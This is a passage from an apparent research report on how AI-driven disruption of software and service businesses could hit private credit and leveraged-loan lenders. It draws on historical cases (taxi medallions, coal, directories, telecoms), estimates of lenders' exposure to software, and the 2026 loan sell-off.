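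The first ride-hailing service arrived in May 2011, according to a timeline by the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates and insures credit unions, the member-owned lenders that financed many medallions. Medallion prices kept rising for at least two years before the collapse began. VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014), a reprint from the New York Times, put the average price of an individual medallion at $872,000 in October 2014, down 17% from the spring of 2013. The city had been publishing figures that showed flat prices, and removed them when the newspaper asked about them. A lender using those figures to value its collateral would have missed the decline.

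Borrowers then quickly fell behind. Melrose Credit Union, in Queens, had $2.1 billion of assets, including about $1.5 billion in more than 3,000 medallion loans, according to the trade paper CU Times (2016). Its overdue medallion loans rose from about $32,000 in January 2014 to $167.7 million at the end of May 2015, according to figures from the credit union's lawyers reported by CU Times (2018). Arrears can jump like this when borrowers have been relying on refinancing. S&P Global's *The Impact of Uber on the Taxi Lending Industry* attributed higher default risk partly to lenders' reluctance to refinance medallion loans. As with Halden, the fall in value harmed borrowers when they needed a new loan.

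CU Times' *Melrose Credit Union Undercapitalized* (2016) reported that Melrose's net worth had fallen from 18% of its assets to 7.49% in a year. The authorities took control of Melrose in February 2017, and it lost another $290 million that year. They closed it in August 2018. They also closed LOMTO, a smaller medallion lender, and merged a third, Bay Ridge, into another credit union. The three failures cost the federal insurance fund $765.5 million, according to the NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2019).

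The inspector general found that poor lending, as well as the arrival of Uber, contributed to the losses. According to RegReport's *OIG cites poor underwriting, unresponsive boards in report* (2019), the credit unions had overvalued medallions, given too little attention to whether borrowers could repay, and ignored examiners' complaints. Federal law limits most credit unions' business loans to 175% of their net worth, but these lenders were exempt because they existed to make such loans. The regulator could have reduced the loss by acting sooner and more forcefully. It had begun discussing changes in the taxi market with other regulators in October 2012.

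Medallion losses reached lenders well outside the taxi business. Four New York credit unions had together sold more than $814.5 million of business loans to other lenders by mid-2015, according to CU Times' *Loan Participations Spread Taxi Medallion Pain* (2015). Medallion loans were held by 122 credit unions, according to CU Times' *Medallion Loans on Books at 122 Credit Unions* (2015). Most of the lenders that bought loans survived, because medallions were a small part of their lending.

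The banks make the same point more clearly. Signature Bank had $815 million of medallion loans at the end of 2015, more than half as much as Melrose. They were only 3.4% of its lending, as Banking Exchange's *Taxi medallion lending disclosures at select US banks* shows. In mid-2017 Signature cut the value of its remaining loans from $603 million to $325 million, American Banker's *Taxi loan book's value cut almost 50% at Signature Bank* reported. In early 2018 it cut them again, to about $160,000 per medallion. Its quarterly profit fell by 74%, but it still made $34.5 million, according to American Banker's *Signature Bank's profits plummet on steep writedown of taxi loans*. (Signature failed in 2023, after a run by depositors that had nothing to do with taxis.)

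The insurance fund absorbed the loss easily. The three failures cost it about 5% of the $15.8 billion it held at the end of 2018, and in March 2019 it still had enough to return $160.1 million to credit unions. Another credit union took over Melrose's members and deposits. The drivers had no such protection, and more than 950 medallion owners filed for bankruptcy.

The NCUA recovered little on the loans it inherited. In February 2020 it sold about 4,500 of them to an investment firm, Marblegate, for a reported $350 million, according to American Banker's *After 18-month process, NCUA sells taxi medallion loan portfolio*. That is about $78,000 per loan. Melrose's loans had averaged around $500,000 four years earlier, so the sale brought in very roughly 15 cents on the dollar. The price per loan was also less than half of what a medallion was then selling for, which suggests that the NCUA accepted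 a low price to get rid of the loans. A later city relief scheme cut drivers' debts from an average of $550,000 to $170,000 each, according to CU Collaborate's *NYC Taxi Drivers Getting Relief from Loans Made by CUs, Others*.

But waiting would not have restored the medallions' original value. They sold for about $115,000 in October 2025, even after a year of rising prices (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*). According to the same article, Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, one of Medallia's lenders, had cited medallions to investors as a warning about disruption.

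### US coal companies

Coal miners faced cheaper competition from natural gas once drillers learned to extract it from shale. US coal output fell by about a third between 2011 and 2016. *Distressed Coal*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), called the industry's difficulties probably unprecedented and listed competition from other energy sources among the causes.

The miners had also borrowed when prices were at their peak. Public Citizen's *Alpha, Arch, Peabody Energy* (2016) blamed the three companies' failure on debt they took on in 2011 to expand in the coal used for making steel, expecting Chinese demand to keep growing. Public Citizen is a campaign group and wanted to rebut the industry's claim that environmental rules were to blame. But an analyst at the bank Macquarie, quoted in E&E News' *Strangled by debt, Peabody faces tough times ahead*, similarly said that the problem at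 Peabody, the largest US coal company, was its balance sheet and not really its assets.

Peabody's US operations all produced more cash than they used in 2015, and the analyst estimated that the company earned about $300 million a year before interest and other expenses. It still filed for bankruptcy in April 2016, after missing a large debt payment. Like Halden, it had working operations that could not support its debt.

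US coal producers lost 94% of their market value in five years and defaulted on almost half of the debt they had issued, according to *No end in sight to coal miners' losses*, a Bloomberg article in the Fort Worth Business Press. The Sierra Club's *Trouble Behind, Trouble Ahead* (2017) estimates that when Peabody filed for bankruptcy, nearly half of US coal came from companies that had been through bankruptcy since 2012 or were still in it.

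Bond investors and loan funds held most of the debt, and how much they recovered depended on the seniority of their claims. Market Realist's *2015* (2015) reported that a group of Walter Energy's senior lenders offered to cancel $1.3 billion of debt and pay $5.4 million in cash for the company's assets, while junior creditors stood to lose their claims. Lenders can make this kind of offer without an outside buyer, which helps when every likely buyer is also in trouble. Peabody eventually repaid its most senior lenders in full, while its unsecured bondholders took heavy losses.

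Coal lenders also faced competing claims that software lenders mostly will not. Mining companies must clean up their mines, and Moody's expected most of those obligations to survive bankruptcy, leaving less for creditors, according to Mining Weekly's *Moody's expects Chapter 11 process to herald new era for US coal*. Promises to retired miners were easier to escape. Patriot Coal shed almost all of its $1.4 billion in non-pension retiree benefits, so former employees took part of the loss. Bankruptcy was also expensive. According to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Coal Enters a Post-Bankruptcy Market. What Happens Then?*, Alpha, Arch and Peabody lost a combined $763 million between August 2015 and the middle of 2016.

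No large lender failed because of coal, even though many oil producers were also defaulting after the 2014 fall in oil prices. Coal companies' debt was spread across many investors, few of whom had put most of their money into mining.

Becker and Ivashina's method would not count the rise of shale drillers as disruption for coal, because it sorts companies by industry and treats coal and gas as separate industries. They acknowledge this problem using the example of Google taking advertising from local newspapers. US newspapers' advertising revenue fell by about half between 2005 and 2010. Their estimates may therefore miss some of the most damaging cases, in which the threat comes from outside the industry.

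### Printed directories

In 2006, a yellow pages publisher looked like an excellent borrower. Plumbers and lawyers paid every year to appear in the book, the publisher kept around half of its revenue as EBITDA, and it needed little new equipment. Lenders later liked software companies for much the same reasons.

Verizon spun off its directory business as Idearc in November 2006, leaving it with about $9 billion of debt. A federal court later found that Idearc had been worth at least $12 billion at the time, so its lenders had a cushion of about a quarter of the company's value. Then small businesses began moving their advertising to search engines. Idearc's revenue fell by only about 7% in 2008, as Halden's did, but the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2009, 28 months after the spin-off. R.H. Donnelley, a rival that had borrowed to buy other directory publishers, filed for bankruptcy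 that May with more than $9 billion of debt.

The financial crisis makes it hard to say how much of this was due to obsolescence. Small businesses were cutting their advertising anyway, and almost nobody would refinance a company with that much debt in early 2009. But directory revenue kept falling after the economy recovered, which is clearer evidence of obsolescence.

Banks, CLOs and other funds held the loans, and other investors held the bonds. Idearc's secured lenders exchanged their claims for $2.75 billion of new loans, some cash and most of the shares in the reorganised company. Its bondholders received a small part of the shares. Donnelley removed about $6.4 billion of debt, mainly by exchanging bonds for shares. These shares later became almost worthless, so counting them at their 2010 value would overstate the final recovery.

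The two companies merged into Dex Media in 2013, using a second bankruptcy to change the terms of their loans, and Dex Media filed for bankruptcy again in 2016. Between 2010 and 2016, their combined debt fell from roughly $6 billion to $2.4 billion because lenders took most of the spare cash and the companies bought back some loans at a discount. Of the four, this is the best example of lenders running off a dying business. The lenders recovered a lot of money, but only after writing off a large part of the original debt, and the company still ended up defaulting again.

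Lenders' losses on yellow pages publishers caused no wider trouble that anyone could distinguish from the financial crisis. Mortgage losses were many times larger, and the institutions that failed in 2008 did not fail because of directory debt.

### Telecoms in 2001 and 2002

Telecoms companies borrowed far more than medallion owners, miners or publishers. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2002 that they had borrowed more than $1 trillion worldwide between 1998 and 2001. Much of the money paid for fibre-optic networks and mobile phone licences.

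Telecom companies built too much capacity because they misjudged demand. Industry executives often repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, while the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold. A company that built for the faster rate would have about 250 times the capacity it needed if traffic grew at the slower one.

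New equipment made the glut worse by sending many wavelengths of light down a single fibre, which greatly increased the capacity of cables already in the ground. Companies that had borrowed to build networks at 1998 costs had to compete with capacity that was much cheaper to provide. This obsolescence reduced the price of the product without reducing demand for it.

Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later paid $250 million for 61.5% of it, a price that valued all the new shares at about $400 million. Creditors received the remaining shares, some cash and new notes, together worth a few cents on the dollar. WorldCom, a much larger company, had a stock market value of about $180 billion in 1999 and filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with around $41 billion of debt. Most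 of its bondholders got back about 36 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares. WorldCom had also committed one of the largest accounting frauds in US history, so its bondholders' losses are a poor measure of the losses technology alone would have caused.

Pension funds, insurers, bond funds and banks lost money, as did equipment makers that had lent to their own customers. When the telecoms company Winstar failed in 2001, Lucent lost a customer that also owed it money. Lending by suppliers was one of the clearest ways that trouble spread beyond the sector, but it hurt them more than it hurt the financial system.

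No major US bank failed over telecoms loans. Greenspan attributed this partly to loan sales and credit derivatives, which had moved losses from banks to insurers, pension funds and others. His argument looked weaker after 2008, when banks and insurers turned out to have kept or guaranteed much of the risk they appeared to have passed on, but it may still have been right about 2002. Spreading losses helps when the final holders can absorb them, and it is easier to judge afterwards whether they can.

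Overbuilding differs from obsolescence in a way that matters to lenders, because demand can catch up with overbuilt assets. The fibre still worked, and internet traffic eventually grew enough to use much of it, so investors who bought networks cheaply could do well. Demand for printed directories was never going to recover. A help-desk product that AI has replaced would be much more like a printed directory than a fibre network.

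### Do stressed sectors usually recover?

MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026), a study of private credit, suggests that lenders often worry too much. After shares in lenders to software companies fell in early 2026, MSCI looked at earlier periods when a single sector of the US high-yield bond market came under pressure. It counted a sector as stressed if its bonds yielded more than 5 percentage points above government bonds and at least 1 point more than the high-yield market as a whole.

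Private loans to the stressed sectors then beat private credit as a whole by an average of 0.7% over one year and by 2.2% a year over five years, which compounds to more than 11%. MSCI's explanation is that investors overreact at first, but most of the expected defaults don't happen and the loans keep paying high interest.

This is useful evidence against panic, but it comes from few episodes. Five-year results exist only for stress that began by early 2021, and private credit was still a small market in the early 2010s. The qualifying cases probably include oil companies after 2014 and businesses that the pandemic closed in 2020. Oil prices rose again and customers returned to restaurants, so an average based mainly on such cases is weak evidence about a lasting shock.

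The result is also relative, so a sector can beat the market average while its lenders lose money, if the rest of the market does worse. A lender with a large loan to one displaced company cannot earn the sector's average return.

The average might hide losses like those in the directory and medallion cases. High interest on a loan to Idearc in 2007 would not have made up for the loss of principal two years later, and a medallion lender who waited until 2025 would still not have seen a recovery.

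### Why some lenders failed and others did not

The size of the fall in value does not explain which lenders failed. Signature and Melrose both lent mainly against New York medallions, yet Signature stayed profitable while Melrose closed. A simple rule accounts for most of the difference. A lender's equity runs out when:

share of assets in the sector × loss rate on those assets > equity as a share of assets

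Before the trouble began, Melrose's equity was 18% of its assets. Medallion loans made up about 71% of those assets, so a 25% loss on the loans was enough to wipe out the equity. Signature could have lost its entire $815 million in medallion loans and given up less than six quarters of profit, measured before the write-downs at its early 2018 rate.

By this rule, most private credit funds are much closer to Signature. A BDC with $1 of debt for each dollar of equity has equity equal to half its assets. If a fifth of its loans were to software companies, it would keep most of its equity even if all of those loans became worthless. A fund with the same debt and 70% of its loans in software would run out of equity if it lost 71% of the value of those software loans.

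The rule treats each lender separately, but software is a large holding for many lenders at once. A hundred funds that each lose a tenth of their value may all survive and still stop lending to other companies in the same month. The rule also assumes that a lender has time to absorb losses. Deposit insurance gave most of Melrose's savers little reason to run, and coal and telecoms bondholders could sell their bonds to each other but could not demand early repayment from the company. Investors in semi-liquid funds, however, can ask for their money back every quarter.

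| Case | Fall in value | Where the debt sat | What lenders got back | What happened to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medallions, specialist credit unions | 78% in four years | About 71% of Melrose's assets | Very roughly 15 cents on the dollar in the 2020 sale | Several failed, and three of them cost the insurance fund $765.5 million |
| Medallions, diversified banks | The same | 3.4% of Signature's loans and 1.3% of BankUnited's | Signature valued its loans at about $160,000 per medallion in 2018 | Lower profits |
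| Coal | 94% of share value in five years | Many bond and loan investors | Up to the full amount for senior lenders, often little for junior ones | Losses, but no large failure |
| Directories | From at least $12 billion to bankruptcy in 28 months at Idearc | Banks, CLOs and other funds | New loans, cash and shares for secured lenders, mostly shares for bondholders | Losses that are hard to separate from the 2008 crisis |
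| Telecoms | From about $180 billion of share value to bankruptcy in three years at WorldCom | Bond investors, banks and equipment makers | About 36 cents for most WorldCom bondholders, a few cents at Global Crossing | Large losses and damage to suppliers, but no major US bank failed |

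## How much lending depends on businesses that AI could displace?

Software companies owe at least a fifth of private credit and between 13% and 15% of US leveraged loans. Published estimates of the private credit share run from 8% to 40%, because analysts disagree about which companies sell software and which loans to count. Some of these borrowers face little risk from AI, while some businesses outside software, including some call centres and publishers, are highly exposed.

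### Why the estimates run from 8% to 40%

Lending by private credit funds to software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies rose from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. SaaS companies rent out software by subscription, as Marlow and Halden do. Lending to them reached 19% of all direct loans, while the share for BDCs was a little over 15%.

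Other analysts got very different answers. The lowest estimate is in *SaaS borrowers account for just 8% of 2025 private credit loans* (2026), by KBRA DLD, the direct-lending data service of the rating agency KBRA. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), another BIS publication, used the loan-by-loan reports that BDCs must file. *Octus Private Credit Software Analysis Reveals Almost 30% Exposure to BDCs* (Wang and Fischer) studied 155 BDC portfolios, and Fischer updated the result in *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus’ Q1’26 BDC Portfolio Analysis*. Alternative Credit Investor's *KBRA* (2026) reported the rating agency's own estimate. The highest figure comes from Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, in Bloomberg's *Private credit's software bet is even bigger than it appears* (2026). UBS instead estimated the share of lending at elevated risk from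 AI, as Ankura's *Does Private Credit Really Have an AI Problem?* reports.

| Estimate | Share | Which borrowers count | Which loans make up the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRA DLD | 8% | SaaS companies with a private equity owner | $327 billion of private credit loans made in 2025 |
| BIS, BDCs | Over 15% | SaaS companies | BDC loans in 2025 |
| BIS, all direct lenders | 19% | SaaS companies | All direct loans at the end of 2025 |
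| Avalos and colleagues | 21% | All software companies | BDC loans at the end of 2025 |
| KBRA, in Alternative Credit Investor | 22% | All software companies | Debt of over 2,400 mid-sized companies |
| Wang and Fischer | 29% | Any company whose main service is software | BDC investments in September 2025 |
| Fischer | 32% | The same | BDC investments in March 2026 |
| Zelter, in Bloomberg | About 40% | Software companies | Private credit to sponsor-owned companies |
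| UBS, in Ankura | 25% to 35% | Companies at elevated risk from AI | Private credit portfolios |

The BDC figures differ mostly because the studies define software differently. Wang and Fischer found $153 billion of software investments and Avalos and colleagues about $115 billion, in portfolios of nearly the same total size. Wang and Fischer classified companies by what they do, so they included many that BDCs had filed under information technology, business services or healthcare technology. The BIS figure of 15% is lower because it leaves out software companies that are not SaaS.

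The direct lenders that publish least may have a larger share of their loans in software than BDCs do. SaaS makes up 15% of BDCs' loans and 19% of all direct loans. Avalos and colleagues conclude that BDCs and direct lenders as a whole have roughly similar exposure, but they compare a 21% figure for BDCs that covers all software with the 19% figure for all direct lenders, which covers only SaaS. If direct lenders as a whole hold SaaS and other software in the same proportions as BDCs, software could be as much as 27% of all direct loans.

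The share of lending that goes to software also depends on the total used. If $500 billion is 19% of direct loans, the total is about $2.6 trillion, nearly twice the Federal Reserve's count for the United States, so the BIS figure must include loans in other countries. Dividing $500 billion by the US total would give 36%. Lenders can also choose a total that suits them. Ares Management told investors that it had much less in software than the industry average, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt*. Yet its fund Ares Capital, the largest BDC, had 23% in software, according to venture investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog post *The other leverage in software and AI*. Both claims can be true because Ares Management runs many other funds.

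Zelter's 40% is harder to explain. He counted only loans to companies with a private equity sponsor, and sponsors favor software companies, but KBRA's borrowers also have sponsors and its figure was 22%. Apollo was telling investors at about the same time that it had already cut its software holdings, so a high figure for the industry made Apollo look better. The two SaaS estimates are also hard to reconcile. KBRA DLD found that SaaS made up 9% of the $1 trillion of loans in its historical database, less than half the BIS share. KBRA DLD puts other software in a separate group, so it may use a stricter definition of SaaS.

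The UBS range is an estimate of lending to borrowers that AI might hurt, whereas software exposure covers all lending to software companies, whether or not AI threatens them. UBS put technology at about 24% of BDC holdings. If BDCs are typical of private credit, the top of the range implies that at least a tenth of private credit has gone to vulnerable companies in other sectors. UBS also considered private credit more exposed than leveraged loans or high-yield bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI*.

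### Leveraged loans and CLOs

Software makes up a smaller share of the leveraged loan market. It accounts for 15% of US syndicated loans according to S&P data in Alternative Credit Investor's *Software sell-off sparks credit fears, but experts say debt is safe* (2026), and 13% according to Bloomberg, based on a Morningstar index. The share is lower still in CLOs that buy these loans. In *AI-Driven Software Loan Selloff Tests US CLOs' Largest Sector Exposure*, Wang found 12.1% in the United States and 9.1% in Europe, while Moody's estimated 10% and 6%. The software share is higher, at 19%, in CLOs that hold private loans to mid-sized companies.

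If software companies owe 20% to 25% of the $1.4 trillion of US private credit and 13% to 15% of the $1.55 trillion of US leveraged loans, they owe roughly $480 billion to $580 billion in total. This is around 4% of the debt of US nonfinancial companies, but it makes up a large share of what certain lenders own.

The five largest BDCs own 37% of all BDC software loans, and the ten largest own more than half, according to Avalos and colleagues. About 60% of BDC software lending goes to companies that borrow from at least seven BDCs, up from less than 10% in 2015. An investor who spreads money across several BDCs may therefore hold pieces of the same loan through more than one of them.

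### Software loans under other names

Many lenders classify software loans under other industries. Bloomberg reviewed thousands of holdings at seven BDCs and found at least 250 software investments, worth over $9 billion, that one or more of the BDCs had classified this way. Sixth Street listed Pricefx, which sells pricing software, under business services. Apollo listed Kaseya, which makes software for IT departments, under specialty retail. Golub listed the software company Restaurant365 under food products. Blue Owl classified at least four companies as software in its technology fund but not in its largest listed BDC.

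Most of this has a reasonable explanation. Some BDCs classify a borrower by the industry it sells to, and PYMNTS's *Private Credit Funds Understating Their Exposure to Software Struggles* notes that they did so before anyone was worried about AI. Restaurant365 would suffer if restaurants closed, so grouping it with food companies helps an investor judge how it might do in a recession, but not whether an AI product could do the same job. A fund could hold a dozen such companies, each classified under a different industry, without appearing to have a large position in any of them.

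Misclassification is a bigger problem for comparing two funds from their public reports than for estimating industry totals. For the totals, Avalos and colleagues used a data provider's industry categories, and KBRA classified borrowers from their financial statements and credit agreements.

Industry labels also affect which loans CLO managers can buy. CLOs typically limit any one industry to between 10% and 15% of their loans, according to the asset manager L&G (2026). Another manager, RBC GAM, says that CLOs are getting close to their software limits. If a CLO's rules count a medical billing company as healthcare, the manager can buy its loan without counting it toward the software limit, so the limit protects noteholders less than they may think. If the rules count it as software, the CLOs that usually buy its loans may be unable to buy more when the company needs to refinance.

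### When the loans come due

Most software borrowers don't have to repay soon. S&P Global counts about $80 billion of software debt due in 2026 and a combined $386 billion due in 2028 and 2029. When Wang and Fischer examined BDCs' software loans in September 2025, only 9.7%, or about $15 billion, were due before 2028.

Bloomberg's *Private Markets’ Software Pain Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (2026) reported that more than $200 billion of technology bonds and leveraged loans are due by the end of 2028. According to Morningstar's *PitchBook’s Lukatsky on Where Cracks Are Appearing in Private Credit*, the data firm PitchBook estimates that about $40 billion of software loans are due in 2028 and that more than half of them are rated B-minus or lower.

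Murugaboopathy (2026) found in *For private credit borrowers, big maturity walls are further out* that BDC loan maturities across all industries also peak in 2028 and 2029, and Avalos and colleagues found no earlier peak for software than for other sectors. A software company with a loan due in 2028 will therefore have to compete with many other borrowers for new financing.

The amount due in 2028 will probably shrink before then, because borrowers try to refinance early. The cybersecurity company Proofpoint, for example, asked lenders to extend $5 billion of loans due in 2028 by two years, Octus reports. Proofpoint expected to pay a spread of a little over 4 percentage points instead of 3, which would cost it at least $50 million more a year. RBC GAM expects other companies with access to the markets to do the same in 2027. The companies that still have debt due in 2028 will then be disproportionately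 those that lenders didn't want to refinance, so the smaller total could carry a higher risk of default.

Lenders are also making shorter loans. According to Octus, new syndicated software loans could run for five years instead of the customary seven, and some investors expect three or four. Shorter loans let lenders reconsider sooner, but a company that borrows for three years in 2026 would have to refinance in 2029, when many others will be trying to do the same.

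### Businesses outside software

Business services is the largest sector in BDC portfolios, ahead of information technology at about a quarter, and Avalos and colleagues say AI may affect it too. Alternative Credit Investor reports that KBRA names healthcare services, commercial and professional services, and media as other sectors facing disruption. These categories are broad. Business services can include both a company that cleans offices and one that answers customers' emails, so the sector's size is a poor measure of the risk.

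Comparable loan figures are hard to find for the businesses that people most often expect AI to hurt, such as call centres, IT outsourcers, advertising agencies, publishers and education companies. But some companies' share prices reflect investors' fears. Tunguz notes that shares in LegalZoom and Thomson Reuters fell 12% after Anthropic announced AI agents for legal work, and compares this with ChatGPT's effect on Chegg, which sells homework help.

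Unlike a software company, a call centre can cut much of its costs when it loses work. Suppose one has revenue of $300 million, a wage bill of $255 million and EBITDA of $45 million. If AI takes over enough calls to reduce revenue by $20 million, the company can cut about $17 million in wages, so EBITDA falls by only $3 million. Halden's EBITDA fell by the full $20 million because its costs were fixed. But if the call centre's clients use the threat of AI to negotiate a $20 million discount for the same work, its EBITDA also falls by the full $20 million, or 44%. The same reasoning applies to IT outsourcers that charge by the hour. Lenders to these companies should therefore worry more about falling prices than about lost volume.

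European banks have been more optimistic about AI's effect on their borrowers. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) studied banks' estimates, from 2021 to 2024, of the chance that unlisted companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain would default within a year. They measured how much of the work in each industry AI could do, and used Google searches and Wikipedia views to track public attention to AI. When attention rose by one standard deviation, banks lowered their default estimates for the most exposed quarter of industries by about 5% relative to the rest, which is equivalent to lowering a 2% chance of default to 1.9%.

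The reduction was larger for companies that rely less on labour (about 7%) than for those that rely on it more (3%). AI makes production cheaper for a manufacturer with a large back office, but it may replace what a staffing or outsourcing company sells. Banks' estimate of a market leader's default risk also rose by about 8% relative to that of the smallest company in the same exposed market, and banks were more likely to end their relationships with leaders. This resembles Becker and Ivashina's finding that incumbents default more often when newcomers succeed.

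These estimates reflect what banks believed, and the sample ends before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 became widely used. Buchetti and colleagues also say it is too early to know whether the average improvement was justified. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that AI will harm every company in an exposed industry.

Weistroffer's European Central Bank study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), also covered companies outside software. It used an indicator to identify companies for which AI creates opportunities or risks. A sizeable share qualified, mainly in information technology and finance, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Because the indicator includes companies that expect to gain from AI, the result cannot be added to the UBS estimate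 or compared directly with it.

### What makes a software company hard to replace

Marlow's software holds years of patients' bills and appointments. A dental practice that wanted to leave would have to move those records without losing any, retrain its staff and connect the new system to insurers. Software that stores an organisation's main records is called a system of record. A tool that turns notes into marketing copy holds nothing its customers need to keep, so they can replace it in an afternoon.

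BDC managers say that software is safest when it is deeply embedded in a customer's work, serves a regulated market or depends on data that nobody else has, according to Wang and Fischer. The managers see more risk in single-function tools, particularly those that create content. Regulation helps because a hospital or a bank may have to show that a new system is reliable before using it. Proprietary data helps because an AI model can copy the features of a credit-checking product much more easily than its decades of repayment records.

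How a company charges can matter as much as what it sells. KBRA DLD points out that AI can reduce the number of paid user seats. This happened with Halden's airline customer. If Halden had charged for each enquiry handled through its system, the airline's bill might not have fallen. But switching to that pricing is risky for a heavily indebted company, because revenue may dip during the switch while interest payments stay the same.

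None of these protections is permanent. An AI agent could make it cheaper to move records to another system. It could also read and update Marlow's database for the receptionists, so that a practice kept Marlow but paid for fewer users. Avalos and colleagues expect some established companies to keep their customers by adding AI to their products, but to earn thinner margins. Such a company may stay in business but earn too little to refinance its debt.

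### How lenders and rating agencies sort borrowers

About three quarters of BDC software lending is to companies selling productivity, automation and other general tools, the categories that Avalos and colleagues think AI can replace most directly. KBRA describes the risk as "diffuse and manageable" and says that most borrowers close to the software industry have the business models, finances and time to adapt. These views are partly compatible because Avalos and colleagues sorted companies by type of product, while KBRA also considered how each company was financed and when its debt was due. A company may be able to manage its debt even if AI could replace its product. KBRA has better data on individual borrowers, but it earns fees from rating many of the vehicles that hold their loans.

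The risk depends heavily on when the loans are due. Of every $100 that BDCs lend, about $16 goes to the more replaceable kinds of software. If those loans have the same maturities as other software loans, only about $1.50 of the $16 is due before 2028. This is why KBRA's review of software and technology companies focused on those with debt due soon. The other $14.50 could become riskier as AI improves, or safer if the borrowers adapt.

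Li and colleagues sorted the software companies in CLOs by how well protected they were from competition. They considered the steep rise in debt maturing in 2028 and 2029 a major concern only for the two weaker categories. Fund managers use similar tests. Shperlik (2026) reports in *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending* that they look for low loan-to-value ratios, proprietary data and strong cash flow. Lenders seem to have started applying such tests late, since Avalos and colleagues found that software companies were still paying about the same spreads as other borrowers at the end of 2025.

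A low loan-to-value ratio is the least reliable of these tests. Marc Lipschultz, co-chief executive of Blue Owl, said that its software loans averaged 30% of borrowers' enterprise value and that he expected Blue Owl to get its money back, according to Advisor Perspectives. But Morgan Stanley found that software companies in private credit portfolios have more debt relative to earnings than companies in any other industry, PYMNTS reports. Both can be true when buyers pay very high prices relative to earnings. A company bought for 20 times EBITDA with debt of 6 times EBITDA has a loan-to-value ratio of 30%. At Halden's later multiple of 7, the same debt would give a ratio of 86%.

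## What have loan prices, earnings and defaults shown so far?

Software loan prices have fallen sharply, but few software companies have defaulted so far. A loan's yield rises as its price falls, and software loans yielded more than 13% in late November 2026, up from about 9% early in the year, according to EconoTimes. The rating agency Fitch put the default rate of software companies with private credit loans at 0.6% for the year to August, as Yang Chen (2026) reported in *US private credit default rate rises to 6.3%*. Either investors are overestimating the risk, or most of the defaults will come when the loans fall due.

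### The sell-off

The average price that buyers offered for US leveraged loans peaked at 97.58 cents on the dollar in July 2025, according to PitchBook's monthly summary of the US leveraged loan index. That autumn, Thoma Bravo was merging Calabrio and Verint Systems, two sellers of call-centre software. Octus reported that it was hard to attract investors to a $1.5 billion loan for the merger, and that some were worried about AI's threat to call centres. The Spanish bank Santander had to keep part of a $2.7 billion financing for the Verint buyout, according to Bloomberg's *Loan Investors Learn to Say ‘No’ More Often* (2025).

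Software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, and shares in business development companies (BDCs) by about 10%, according to the BIS. BDCs with a lot of software lending did about 5 percentage points worse than those with little. BDC shares also fell further below net asset value, which may mean investors doubted the funds' own valuations of their loans.

The steepest falls followed product releases by the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 it launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, with plug-ins for specific business tasks. Vukelj reports that investors feared customers would use such tools to build their own software and cancel expensive subscriptions. The S&P 500's software and services index fell seven trading days in a row and lost about $1 trillion of market value from 28 January, according to JRJ's *“AI disrupts everything” meets refinancing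 pressure* (2026). S&P Global also mentions Anthropic products that made it easier and cheaper to write code.

Loan prices followed within days. Investors call a loan distressed when it trades below about 80 cents on the dollar. In the four weeks to 4 February, more than $17.7 billion of technology loans became distressed, bringing the total to $46.9 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026). S&P Global found that the median price offered for a software loan fell from 92.2 cents in February to 86 cents in mid-March.

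Loans to other borrowers fell much less. Octus calculated that software loans had fallen by 7.76% since mid-January and the whole leveraged loan index by 1.85%. Software made up 15.89% of the index, so it accounted for about two thirds of the decline, and all other loans fell by about 0.7%. Higher interest rates or fear of a recession would probably have hurt the rest of the market more.

Part of the discount in a price of 86 cents is compensation for uncertainty, so investors expected to lose less than 14% of their money. If the whole fall from 92.2 to 86 cents reflected expected losses, and lenders recover half of what they are owed after a default, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance that a typical software borrower defaults before repaying its loan by about 12 percentage points. The true increase was probably smaller, since some holders were selling regardless of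 price. A UBS banker told Octus there was a "sell everything mentality" in March.

Prices then partly recovered. Software loans lost 4.17% in February and gained 1.36% in the first 24 days of March, according to Morningstar. Leveraged loans as a whole returned 1.88% in the second quarter. But buyers were selective. In the month to late March, the average technology loan rated triple-C, one of the lowest ratings, lost almost 2 cents on the dollar, while the average double-B loan barely moved, according to Creditflux's *Investors push rebound in quality software credits*. Li and colleagues thought the market might have oversold the loans of better-protected software companies, but prices for the most vulnerable tenth could be fair.

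The recovery had ended by early October, when $139.8 billion of US leveraged loans traded at 80 cents on the dollar or less. That was almost 90% more than a year earlier and only $4 billion below the record set in May 2020. Technology companies owed 39% of the total. These figures come from JPMorgan, as reported in Li Jia (2026), *US deeply distressed loans rise to their highest since 2020*. By then there were worries besides AI. The Federal Reserve had turned to raising interest rates, and the October sell-off spread beyond software, according to PitchBook's *Leveraged Loans*.

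### Borrowers' results

Private companies rarely publish their revenue growth or customer retention, so most of the evidence comes from lenders and rating agencies. That evidence has been fairly reassuring about software. KBRA found that software borrowers were entering the AI transition in relatively strong financial health. It also considered inflation, energy prices and high interest rates a greater near-term risk to credit than AI.

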